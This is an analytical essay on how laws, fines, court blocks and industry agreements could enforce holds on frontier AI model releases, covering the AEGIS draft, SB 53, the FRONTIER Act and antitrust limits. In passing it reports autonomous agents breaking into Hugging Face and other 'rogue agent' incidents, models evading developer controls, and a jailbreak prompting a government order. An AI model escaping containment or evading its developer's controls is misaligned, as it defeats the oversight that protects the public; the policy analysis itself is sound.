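The most disputed text is the AEGIS Act, a draft by Anthropic that became public in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* repeats Politico's account of the main terms. The government could get a model blocked only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the block.

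### A thousand intrusions

Suppose criminals use a newly released model to break into 1,000 companies, and each break-in costs the victim $5 million. The total loss is $5 billion, but nobody is hurt and no single break-in costs close to $1 billion.

Under SB 53, the break-ins are not a catastrophe if each is a separate incident, and they may also not meet the law's causation requirement if people directed the attacks. The FRONTIER Act could count the model's role as help with a cyber weapon, but it also requires the harm to come from a single incident. Neither text defines "incident". If one gang used one flaw in one product to enter all 1,000 companies over a weekend, a government lawyer could argue that this was a single incident, and the losses of 201 victims would be enough to pass $1 billion. If hundreds of unconnected criminals did the same damage over a year, that argument would probably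 fail, even though the model made the attacks possible in both cases.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike the two state laws, a federal discussion draft from June 2026 did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Under that wording, the full $5 billion could count. AEGIS probably does require a single incident, because Anthropic says its threshold comes directly from California law.

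Twenty of the break-ins would cause the $100 million of damage that the Kill Switch Act requires, and the bill does not require the damage to come from a single incident. The companies would already have lost the money by the time the threshold was met. It is less clear whether the break-ins meet the bill's requirement that the conduct be unintended by "a developer or operator" of the model. The criminals intended it, but the developer presumably did not, and the word "or" suggests that this is enough. The EU definition sets no damage figure, and losses spread over 1,000 companies are close to what it means by harm that can spread at scale, provided that enough of the companies are in Europe.

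| Text | Size | Single incident required | What it allows | The 1,000 break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | Yes | Reports only | Not covered, unless they count as one incident and the model acted without oversight |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Deaths, serious injuries or major property damage | Yes | Reports only | Probably not covered |
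| FRONTIER Act | As in SB 53 | Yes | A hold, if the risk is imminent | Not covered, unless they count as one incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths or $100 million; no minimum for some events | No | Suspension after an incident | Probably covered, after the damage |
| EU AI Act | No figure | No | A hold, withdrawal or recall | Probably covered, if Europe is badly affected |
| AEGIS draft | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Probably | A hold through a court, if the risk is imminent | Probably not covered |

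The single-incident rule can rank a smaller danger above a larger one. A 10% chance of one attack costing $2 billion has an expected cost of $200 million, and it meets the size test if a 10% chance is material. The 1,000 break-ins cost 25 times as much but do not meet the test, because each is a separate incident.

There is still a reason for the rule, because a plain running total of damage would eventually catch any popular product. A service with a billion users would reach $1 billion at one dollar of damage per user. Slow, scattered damage also leaves time for other remedies, such as closing accounts or tightening safeguards.

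One possible fix is to add up the harm from related incidents over a fixed period, such as 30 days. If 1,000 break-ins were spread evenly over a year, the harm would come to about $411 million per period, which is below the threshold. If they were spread over two months, it would come to about $2.5 billion per period, which is above it. That seems roughly right, because other remedies would be too slow to stop the faster series.

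### The argument over the AEGIS threshold

Within days, Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the draft would not let the government act against a model likely to kill only a few people, and would not cover AI-powered fraud. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover fraud only when a model commits it without meaningful oversight and takes more than $1 billion in one incident.

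Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a more detailed case, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin called the draft's bar for federal action "absurdly high", mainly because officials would have to meet several requirements at once. Besides an imminent risk of mass death or a billion dollars of damage, they would have to show in detail, with no deference from the court, that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The court would then have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer, but the draft did not tell it to consider the reasons for the restriction. The draft also appeared to stop states from suspending models to protect their own residents. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is under existing law.

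Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by Mowshowitz. Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law and would neither free companies from liability nor take away the government's other tools. He acknowledged that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". On the burden of proof, he argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed.

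The figures' origin in California's SB 53 is a weaker defence of them than it sounds. SB 53 uses them to determine which dangers a company must plan for and report, and crossing them doesn't stop a release. The threshold for a hold could reasonably be higher than the one for a report, since a mistaken hold does much more harm. But AEGIS also requires that a danger be imminent, come from a short list of causes and meet a demanding test in court, and each requirement excludes some dangers that would meet all the others. For example, a slow biological threat could be excluded solely because it isn't imminent, and the 1,000 break-ins solely because they aren't a single incident.

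Anthropic has grounds to fear abuse. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, noted that emergency powers are among the easiest for a president to turn against a disfavoured company. This risk is a good argument for prompt court review. It less clearly supports a high threshold of harm, because a biased official could exaggerate a danger whether the threshold is high or low.

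Mowshowitz's main example was the July break-in at Hugging Face by an autonomous agent. He argued that such an event would trigger nothing unless it caused 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which overstates the problem as far as reports are concerned. Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. The FRONTIER Act also requires a report for any loss of control, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm. Under SB 53, by contrast, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

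Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading laboratories had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Both AEGIS and the FRONTIER Act concern a foreseeable risk, so officials would not have to wait for such an event before holding a release. They would have to argue that a small escape points to a possible large one, and a developer that wanted to launch would dispute every step of that argument.

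### Capability, failed safeguards or a past incident

Predicting deaths is hard, and most developers have avoided it by setting thresholds for what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine committed to halting deployment under some conditions.

Anthropic had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. A higher threshold covered help to state programmes. OpenAI's "High" level covered meaningful help for a novice with a known biological or chemical threat, and its "Critical" level covered help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat. Microsoft used four levels, and the lowest included models that only repeat public information.

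A capability trigger has a large practical advantage for a third party, because testers can check it before anyone is harmed. It is also crude, because defenders and attackers use the same skills, and a rule based on skill alone would hold back almost every new frontier model. For this reason, the companies' thresholds usually don't stop a release by themselves. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the High level can still be released if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development.

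Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed intervention when an assessment finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even after accounting for its active safeguards. This trigger suits hosted models, though their safeguards can fail suddenly, as when a jailbreak led to the US order against Anthropic's own models that month. Nearly every model has some jailbreak, so the trigger has to specify what a jailbreak must produce to count. A working exploit may justify a hold, but swearing does not. The trigger means little for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards, so testers have to judge those models by what they can do without them.

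Under the same framework, an agency could also act without proof of danger if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was not independent or qualified, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. These triggers seem especially useful against a developer that resists a delay, because the developer controls most of the evidence and benefits from withholding it under a rule that requires proof of harm. If missing evidence can itself trigger a hold, a developer that withholds it risks delaying its own release.

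A law can also take effect only after something has gone wrong, as the Kill Switch Act does with its covered incidents, some of which need not hurt anyone. This avoids most arguments about predicting harm. It can work for a hosted model, but it comes too late for a model whose weights have been published, since an incident can then justify holding only the developer's next model.

### Absolute risk and added risk

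A capability can look alarming in isolation but add little to what people could already do. Absolute risk is all the danger from people using a model, and marginal risk is the part that would not exist without the model. The size of the marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline the model is compared with.

The companies in METR's review chose different baselines. OpenAI measured how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so its baseline does not change when rivals release better models. Google DeepMind compared expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Meta counted only what a model would "uniquely enable", which suggests that a danger stops counting once another product offers the same help.

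SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website as the other source, but not a rival's chatbot. The FRONTIER Act may weaken this rule in its weapons clause, which covers only help that is "not publicly available" and does not repeat that other foundation models don't count as public sources. A developer could argue that a free open-weight model has already made the same help public. That argument would not work under SB 53, because its weapons clause covers any expert-level help.

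The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that a hold can prevent only the harm that the model would add. If five competitors already sell an equivalent model, holding a sixth does little to limit attackers. However, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose that each of ten successive models adds $200 million of expected yearly damage to what the best earlier model allowed. An official who compared each increase with a $1 billion threshold would approve all ten models, although together they add $2 billion. Because each release can raise the baseline for the next, this approach also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

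Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask what the hold covers. A model host that can refuse one file affects only the risk that file adds, but a government that can hold every comparable model affects the total risk and should judge those models together. Anthropic's framework includes a principle that would help here, which is to apply the same standards to models of equivalent capability. Foreign open weights stay available whatever a government orders at home, so it has to accept them as part of the baseline.

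A model's marginal risk is highest at launch and shrinks as substitutes appear. It may be small half a year later, so an assessment needs a date as well as a baseline. Marginal risk can also differ between two skills of the same model. In August, for example, GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them.

### Harms outside the thresholds

None of the US definitions covers job loss, which does not directly kill or injure anyone, destroys no property, and usually follows from lawful use by willing customers. The EU's reference to society as a whole might be broad enough to cover it. But a short hold is a poor remedy, because employers who would replace staff with a model would do so once the hold ended. A delay helps only if someone uses the time, for example to set up retraining or income support, and those take years.

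Surveillance is harder to dismiss, since it can do serious harm without killing anyone. The EU definition covers harm to fundamental rights. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so a legal federal monitoring programme would not qualify, however large. A staged release could increase the harm if government agencies were among the first users. The better remedy is probably to limit who may use the model and for what, and such limits can last long after general release.

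Harm to children is mostly a matter for other laws. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect minors through measures such as age checks, parental controls and rules on sexual content, and Cimino said the AEGIS draft also lets states pass laws about children. The companies' policies rarely treat such harm as a reason to hold a model, although Cohere's lists child sexual exploitation among the uses it guards against. A regulator could reasonably hold back one feature, such as a companion mode for teenagers, until tests show it is safe. Holding back the whole model for that reason would also deny it to adults who never use the feature.

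A release delay does nothing about risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend that use too, and Cimino says the AEGIS draft would let a court do so. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, called this a big improvement. According to him, eight states suing OpenAI have gone further and asked a court to bar any more testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

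Internal danger is hard to fit into a definition built on casualties. A model that speeds up AI research does not hurt anyone directly, but it may help build a successor that does. Capability thresholds handle this better. In METR's review, at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, tracked automated AI research or self-improvement as a danger in its own right. Anthropic's June framework also listed automated research, as a possible amplifier of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The three causes that Politico reported from the October draft do not include it. Under such a law, officials worried about a model that was improving its successor would have to show that the model was also about to evade control or help cause an attack.

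### When a laboratory withholds a finding

In early December 2026 the question arose over cryptography research rather than a model. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked the two laboratories to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The laboratories had told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that they had found with AI. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

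A finding like this is harder to hold back than a model. Someone can leave with the main idea memorized, and no provider can switch it off afterwards. Another capable model may also find the same weakness. The two companies therefore have to protect both the findings and the models that could produce them again. This combines the disclosure problem from software security with the release problem for models.

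None of the US definitions fits the breaking of widely used encryption well. The losses could easily exceed $1 billion, but they might come from many separate thefts, and a threat that is not immediate may not count as imminent. If the FRONTIER Act were law and officials could show an imminent risk, its power to restrict particular uses might let them stop a laboratory from using a model to attack ciphers. That power covers the development and use of models, so it would not clearly let officials stop a researcher from publishing a result already on paper.

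The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026) favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strongest against withholding discoveries for a long time. Withholding them briefly can still give banks and governments time to begin replacing weak cryptography, but only if someone tells them what to replace.

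## Why a developer breaks a delay, and what makes it keep one

Even when the trigger for a delay is clear, a developer that disagrees with it may launch anyway. Its staff may think the model is safe, its investors may expect a release that quarter, and a rival may be about to launch. Anyone who wants the delay to last has to make launching early worse for the developer than waiting, or make it impossible.

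### The condition for compliance

A developer that cares only about money will keep a hold when

G ≤ p × (F + L).

G is the gain from releasing early, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the developer, F is the penalty, and L is the future business the developer would lose as a result. Many developers also care about safety, but a delay that meets this condition doesn't depend on that concern.

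Suppose an early launch would earn a developer an extra $20 million a day. Over a 30-day hold, G is $600 million. If the largest possible fine is $1 million, the developer earns it back in 72 minutes, even if the fine is certain. Now suppose the fine is 3% of a yearly turnover of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, and the developer expects a 50% chance of paying it. The expected fine is $750 million, which is more than G, so waiting is the better choice.

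The larger fine deters only by a thin margin, though, and stops working if the chance of paying it falls below 40%. Slow court proceedings also weaken it. If the developer would pay three years later and discounts future payments at 10% a year, the expected fine is worth only $563 million today.

G is also hard to estimate. Some customers who can't buy the model this month will buy it next month, so counting every sale missed during a hold overstates its cost. But a customer who signs with a competitor in the meantime may stay there for years.

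A public launch is easy to see, so p mostly depends on whether an authority can prove a breach and is willing to impose a large fine. Quieter breaches are harder to catch. For example, a developer could call its launch a "preview" and keep adding customers until it is effectively a general release.

### What current fines punish

Both fines in the example have counterparts in current law. California's SB 53 sets the $1 million maximum, and the EU's AI Act sets the 3% maximum.

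| Law | Maximum fine | Conduct it punishes | Maximum in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, and breaches of the developer's own published safety framework | $1 million for one violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much the same conduct | $1 million for a first violation |
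| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaches of the duties for general-purpose models, refusal of information or access, and failure to carry out a measure the Commission requests | $1.5 billion |

Neither state law punishes early release itself. A developer would violate SB 53 by releasing early only if it had committed to the delay in its own framework. It could also remove that commitment, and because the law allows 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification, a 30-day delay could end before the justification was due. Even if a court counted each day of early release as a separate violation, the penalties would total $30 million, or 5% of the gain.

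The EU fine is better suited to enforcing a delay, because the Commission can tell a developer to restrict a model and then fine it for refusing. If the Commission hasn't told it to restrict the model, a developer that meets its other duties can launch at any time.

Where fines are this small, most of the deterrence has to come from lost business. With a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of punishment, L would have to be about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the example company's yearly turnover. If customers reacted to the launch without waiting for a ruling, half that loss would be enough. A loss of that size is plausible if hospitals or banks stop trusting a supplier, but many customers would be pleased to get the model sooner.

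Lawsuits from people the model harms could add to F. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that liability is vital but not enough on its own, because the incentives don't line up. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost more than that. Victims would also have to show that the model caused their losses, which may be difficult if the attacker used several tools.

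### Fines and blocks

A developer will release early and pay the fine if it expects to earn more than the fine. A block reduces or removes that gain. If a cloud company or a court order takes a hosted model offline after three days, the developer in the example earns $60 million instead of $600 million, and a 50% chance of a $120 million fine is then enough to deter it. If the block prevents the launch altogether, no fine is needed.

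A block and a fine therefore work well together for hosted models, where a fast block makes a modest fine effective. With open weights, no block after the upload can take back the developer's gain, so the fine alone has to deter the launch.

### When a rival may launch first

The gain from an early launch also depends on what competitors do. Suppose the same developer sees a 60% chance that a rival will launch during the 30 days, and expects that waiting would then cost it $1 billion in customers who never come back. Launching early would gain it $600 million in sales and save it another $600 million in expected losses. That $1.2 billion total exceeds the $750 million expected fine, so the fine would no longer deter the developer. If the hold also bound the rival and cut the chance of a rival launch to 10%, the total gain would fall to $700 million, and the fine would be a deterrent again.

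*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models this pressure as a preemption game, in which each player wants to move just before the other. Two developers each choose a release date. Their models improve with time, but more and more slowly. The first to release gets a fraction α of the market, more than half, and the second gets the rest. Both discount later profits at a rate r.

In Qi's example, quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), r is 0.1 and α is 0.7. The units of time are arbitrary. A developer without rivals would release at 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in earnings, and quality would be 91% of the maximum. A developer that lets a rival go first can also wait until 2.40, but it gets only 30% of the market. Leading becomes as profitable as following at the date t that solves

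0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.3 × e^(−0.24) × (1 − e^(−2.40)).

The date is 0.38, when quality is only 32% of the maximum. After that, each developer would rather lead than follow, so neither can safely wait.

The release date is sensitive to the advantage of being first. If the first developer gets 55% of the market instead of 70%, the same equation gives a later date of 1.05. More rivals bring the date forward, because the followers must share what is left. With a third developer and α back at 0.7, the date falls to about 0.17.

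Qi concludes that both developers release at 0.38, but this doesn't quite follow from the model. In a tie, each would get half the market for a poor product, and either could earn about 40% more by letting the other go first and releasing a good product at 2.40. The model better supports the prediction that one developer will rush and the other will release later. Qi also assumes that better AI models do less harm. That may be true of improvements in reliability and safeguards, but an AI model that is better at hacking can do more harm if misused.

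As evidence, Qi points to November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks. But releases can cluster for other reasons, such as new chips reaching all the developers at about the same time. Qi also cites reports that some OpenAI employees asked for delays late that year and were overruled for competitive reasons. This is closer to the mechanism in the model.

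Qi's model supports the case for blocking releases rather than fining developers. A charge equal to the harm from each release moves the release date only from 0.38 to 0.78, because being first is still worth a great deal. A rule that bars release until the AI model reaches a set standard can move the date to 2.64, the best date for society in Qi's example. The regulator would have to know where to set that standard and be able to measure whether an AI model meets it.

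A fixed waiting period can backfire. A developer that must freeze its model at announcement and then wait will announce sooner to keep its place in the race, and the public will get a less finished model on the same date. Qi notes that this problem goes away if the developer can keep improving the model while it waits. A hold should therefore let the developer strengthen its safeguards, even though someone then has to test the new version.

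### When waiting becomes stable

Developers release many models, so one that breaks a hold has to consider what its rivals will do next time. Qi's numbers can be extended to show when this is enough to make a developer keep the hold. Let V be the value of the whole market at the unhurried date of 2.40. If both developers wait, each earns 0.5V from every generation of models. A developer that launches slightly early earns 0.7V from that generation, 0.2V more than by waiting. If its rival then never agrees to wait again, the race returns and each earns 0.3V from every later generation, 0.2V less than if both had kept waiting.

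The one-time gain from launching early therefore equals the loss in each later generation. Waiting is stable if each generation counts for at least half as much to the developer as the one before it. The size of the first-mover advantage doesn't matter in this version, because a larger advantage raises the gain from launching early and the later losses equally.

This result is encouraging because most companies value next year's business at far more than half of this year's. But it assumes there will be another round on equal terms. A developer may not expect one if it is running out of money, or if it thinks its new model will speed up its own research so much that nobody can catch up. A competitor that never agreed to wait can also take the market while the others wait.

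Qi reaches a similar conclusion about voluntary commitments. Developers ignore them and race if nobody can see or punish a breach, but if breaches are visible and punished, both developers can wait longer and do better.

### How companies have behaved

A delay can cost a developer money if a rival releases first. Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one began anyway.

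Anthropic later promised to stop developing or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which hadn't happened. Holden Karnofsky, who helped create the original policy, gave a different reason, that the promise had pressured staff to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments. Any hold that starts with a developer's own test results has this weakness, because a stricter promise gives the developer more reason to find nothing that would trigger it.

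Anthropic said it would still keep the original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals. The preemption model predicts this exception, since a leader risks less by waiting. Qi overstates the case in calling the change a direct confirmation of the model. Soon after dropping the promise, Anthropic was ahead and still chose to keep Mythos from the general public for months. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

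The pauses in the summer of 2026 followed accidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

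On 30 November Anthropic announced two delays, which some news reports treated as one. It postponed pretraining, the long initial stage of building a model, by six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, with no end date. Amodei wrote that the classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026). The headline of Johnson's article, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to the model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two delays.

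Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay also gives up more progress when development is faster. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. The delay was only partial, because smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

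Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could check the original date or the new one, and that the company alone would decide when the model was ready. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepted that some delay had probably happened, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Securities law can therefore make a developer's account of its own plans more believable to anyone trying to enforce a hold, even when no AI law applies.

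Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so even a 1% change is worth about $13 billion to shareholders, over 20 times the gain in the 30-day example. If investors came to see breaking a delay as a sign of legal trouble, they could deter it far better than a US state could. They could also press the developer to release early if a rival's launch made waiting look expensive.

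Amodei believes that market pressure can favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies then became more interested in the practice. In the compliance condition, this pressure adds skilled staff to what a developer could lose by breaking a hold. It probably has most effect on practices that cost little, unlike a hold that loses the developer a month of sales.

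These voluntary delays show that companies will sometimes wait even when it puts them at a real disadvantage, especially after an accident or when they are ahead of competitors. But the delays are poor evidence of how a company would treat one it thought was wrong.

### Agreements among rivals

If developers rush because they fear each other, an agreement to wait together could remove much of the reason to rush. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme for this. Under this scheme, a developer tests its frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, the developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, and notifies other developers, who pause similar work too. The developers resume only after someone has analysed the danger and they have met agreed safety thresholds.

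Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a pause among developers. In the weakest, only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, each signs up with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells everyone when one fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing legal duties. Contracts could make a developer liable for breaking its commitment, and whistleblowers or outside investigators could help uncover breaches.

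When developers pause together, one that reports a dangerous result doesn't fall behind the others, which weakens the motive Karnofsky described for understating results. But a failed test also costs the industry much more than if one developer paused alone, so every developer has a reason to argue that the test was wrong or that its own model isn't "similar". Alaga and Schuett left open the danger threshold and what counts as similar, and a developer resisting a pause would dispute both.

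*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a simpler rule that avoids those disputes. Each developer would leave a minimum gap between its frontier releases, and the gap would grow by two weeks after each release until it reached an agreed limit, perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Outsiders could detect a breach from the release dates alone. But the developers would still have to agree on which updates count as frontier releases, and the rule would delay harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

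Leaders of several laboratories came closer to endorsing coordination in September 2026. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower growth in capabilities, with outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and said his company would accept such evaluators. Elon Musk replied only that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither statement endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support and that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

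None of these statements set a date or said what would happen to a company that carried on. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mainly objects that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors matter only because they are backed by serious government penalties. In the compliance condition, evaluators raise p, the chance of getting caught, but this does little to deter a developer when F, the penalty, is close to zero.

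A promise to slow down if everyone else does is easier to make because it protects a company from being the only one to wait, but a single refusal releases everybody. Tech Trenches described an Anthropic pledge of this kind in June as one "that never has to be kept".

### The Joint Commitment and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

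The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, might give the accord some legal force. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and in 2023 Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, said that this covers AI companies, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes the argument that the FTC could punish companies for breaking public promises. The accord's text helps such a case because it says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

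Some of the promises would be easier to enforce than others. A company that said it had an outside auditor but never hired one would be making a false statement. Proving that its controls weren't "robust" would be much harder, because the accord doesn't define the word. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

The larger problem is that the accord contains no commitment to delay a release. A signatory could launch a model on the day a government asked it to wait and still keep all four commitments. The FTC would have a better case if a company separately told its customers that it would hold a model for 30 days, then released it to everyone on day ten without announcing the change. But a company that announces a change of plan hasn't obviously deceived anyone.

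Fines are also unlikely to change a developer's decision the first time. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, and can then seek a little over $50,000 for each violation. If each day counted as one violation, 30 days of early release would cost about $1.6 million. A second offence could cost far more, because the agency can count violations in other ways. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of an earlier privacy order.

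Cato also points out two gaps in the accord. It doesn't bind a new laboratory that hasn't signed, which brings back the problem of a rival that doesn't wait. It also sets no limits on how the government may respond to a breach, which invites the same political abuse as emergency powers. A company has little reason to comply if the penalty depends on who is in favour with the government.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, includes more governments but is no stricter about release. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.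 Other companies could learn from an alert that a hold might be needed, but the Call doesn't oblige them to begin one.

### The antitrust problem

A binding agreement would face a different legal obstacle, Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact among laboratories to slow development could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. A pact to delay launches has the same problem, because customers get a product later than they would have under competition.

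A good motive may not protect an agreement among laboratories to delay release from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work, holding that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. Laboratories could try to show that a delay improves competition, for example by making customers more willing to trust AI products, but a court might not accept the argument.

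Antitrust law can therefore make keeping an agreement to delay more expensive than breaking it. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so a customer that lost $10 million because of an agreed delay could claim $30 million. The other members also couldn't enforce the agreement against one that launches early, because a court won't enforce an illegal contract.

Using a shared auditor, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, may reduce the risk, because each developer deals with the auditor and not with its competitors. But a court could still find an agreement among the developers if each signs only because it knows the others are signing.

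Each developer can now safely decide on its own to delay a model and publish its reasons, and developers can jointly ask for legislation, but they can't safely promise each other to wait. Holland & Knight considers existing protections only partial. For instance, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research and production, but Congress wrote it for companies that make something together, so it fits poorly when companies agree to hold a model back.

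The cleanest solution is a law or order that imposes the same hold on every developer, because then none of them has to agree to anything. Congress could also create a safe harbour, an exemption for agreements that meet set conditions. A Justice Department letter stating that it doesn't intend to sue would help, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue. Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection, and companies that coordinate after a White House meeting could still be liable.

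The Defense Production Act already offers another route. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials would first have to find a threat to national defence. That might be possible for a model that could attack military networks, but it would be hard to justify for one that mostly helps fraudsters.

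Critics have good reasons to distrust a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slower development under heavy regulation would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors. In Qi's model, though, having fewer developers would reduce the pressure to launch early. The model leaves out prices and the political power of a company with few rivals, so it doesn't show that regulators should welcome a concentrated market.

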